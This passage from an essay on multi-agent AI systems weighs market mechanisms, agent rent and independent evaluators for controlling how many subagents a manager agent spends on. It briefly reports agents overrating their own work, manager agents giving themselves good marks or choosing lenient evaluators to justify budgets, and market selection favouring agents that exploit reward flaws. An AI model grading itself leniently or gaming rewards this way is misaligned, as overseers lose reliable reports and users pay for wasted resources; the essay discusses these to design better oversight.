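On the first task, the market came close to the larger model's accuracy at a tenth of the cost. On the second, it matched the small central agent but cost eight times as much. On hard mathematics, it scored 74.8 percent, compared with 72.6 percent for a prompted controller. Gemp and colleagues trained the bidding strategies by trial and error but only prompted the central agents, so part of the market's advantage may come from training. With a different bidding method, the market scored just 40 percent on the first task.

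Markets also need competition. In a simulated chain of translators with only one buyer at each step, the buyer bid almost nothing, the seller couldn't cover its costs, and one agent after another went bankrupt. A payment rule similar to VCG kept the chain going only with subsidies from the platform, which reached $0.88 at one step when a finished task was worth $1. The market worked with several slightly different competitors at each step, but it handled only one step at a time, so it couldn't replace a manager agent that runs many subagents in parallel.

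*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes something closer to a remedy for growth, in which each agent pays a regular rent and is removed if it runs out of money. Higher rent lowered accuracy on mathematics problems. The paper's main result, 57.0 percent, comes from its best run. The average was 43.9 percent, below the 51.9 percent that the same model achieves without a market. The paper does not compare the market with a manager agent. Rich agents in this system produce new variants of themselves, so selection favours any behaviour that earns money, including tricks that exploit flaws in the reward.

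Hayek's argument may apply less to AI agents than to people. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI makes central control more practical, because it turns local knowledge into data that headquarters can copy and helps headquarters process more of it. A subagent's notes and tool logs are already in that form. In response to a similar objection, Fradkin and Krishnan argue that nobody can fully predict how a model will do on a given task, and that an agent's owner may know things about it that the buyer doesn't. Markets therefore look most useful when agents belong to different companies, and least useful for a team of identical copies.

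### Separating spending from judging

A manager agent that also judges its own results can justify any budget by giving itself good marks. OE Global's *Anthropic details multi-agent harness for long-running applications* describes a system in which one agent plans software, another writes it and a third tests it. Anthropic introduced the separate tester after finding that agents consistently overrated their own mediocre work. A tester tuned to be sceptical gave more useful feedback, but Anthropic first had to turn vague questions of taste into criteria that the tester could apply.

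That system separates doing the work from judging it, and a similar system could separate allocation from evaluation. The user or the surrounding software should choose the evaluator, because a manager agent could pick a lenient one or use evaluation as a reason to launch more subagents. The evaluator should preferably be a different model, because Ansari and colleagues found that models favour their own answers even when they aren't told who wrote them. Some checks don't need a model. Smyth and colleagues, for example, used a program to identify which files an agent had opened.

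The other remedies also depend on independent measurement. Setting a fair price requires knowing what a correct answer is worth, and calculating a difference reward requires someone to judge the result with and without each subagent. Fradkin and Krishnan suggest giving each bidder a quality score based on its past forecasts, its reputation on similar tasks and outside checks of its work, so that the buyer doesn't have to rely on the bid alone.

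An evaluator that sees only the final answer would still encourage managers to use too many resources, since it would score the team of four subagents in the earlier example higher than the team of two. The evaluator also needs information on the resources the team used and what a smaller team would have achieved.

One way to measure how much the last subagent adds is to rerun a random sample of tasks with one subagent fewer. If a manager agent normally uses three, rerunning one task in 20 with two would add about 3 percent to the bill. Reliably detecting that the third subagent adds only 0.04 to the chance of success would take roughly 10,000 tasks. A company that runs agents all day could collect that many, but an individual user would have to rely on measurements by the developer or an outside tester.
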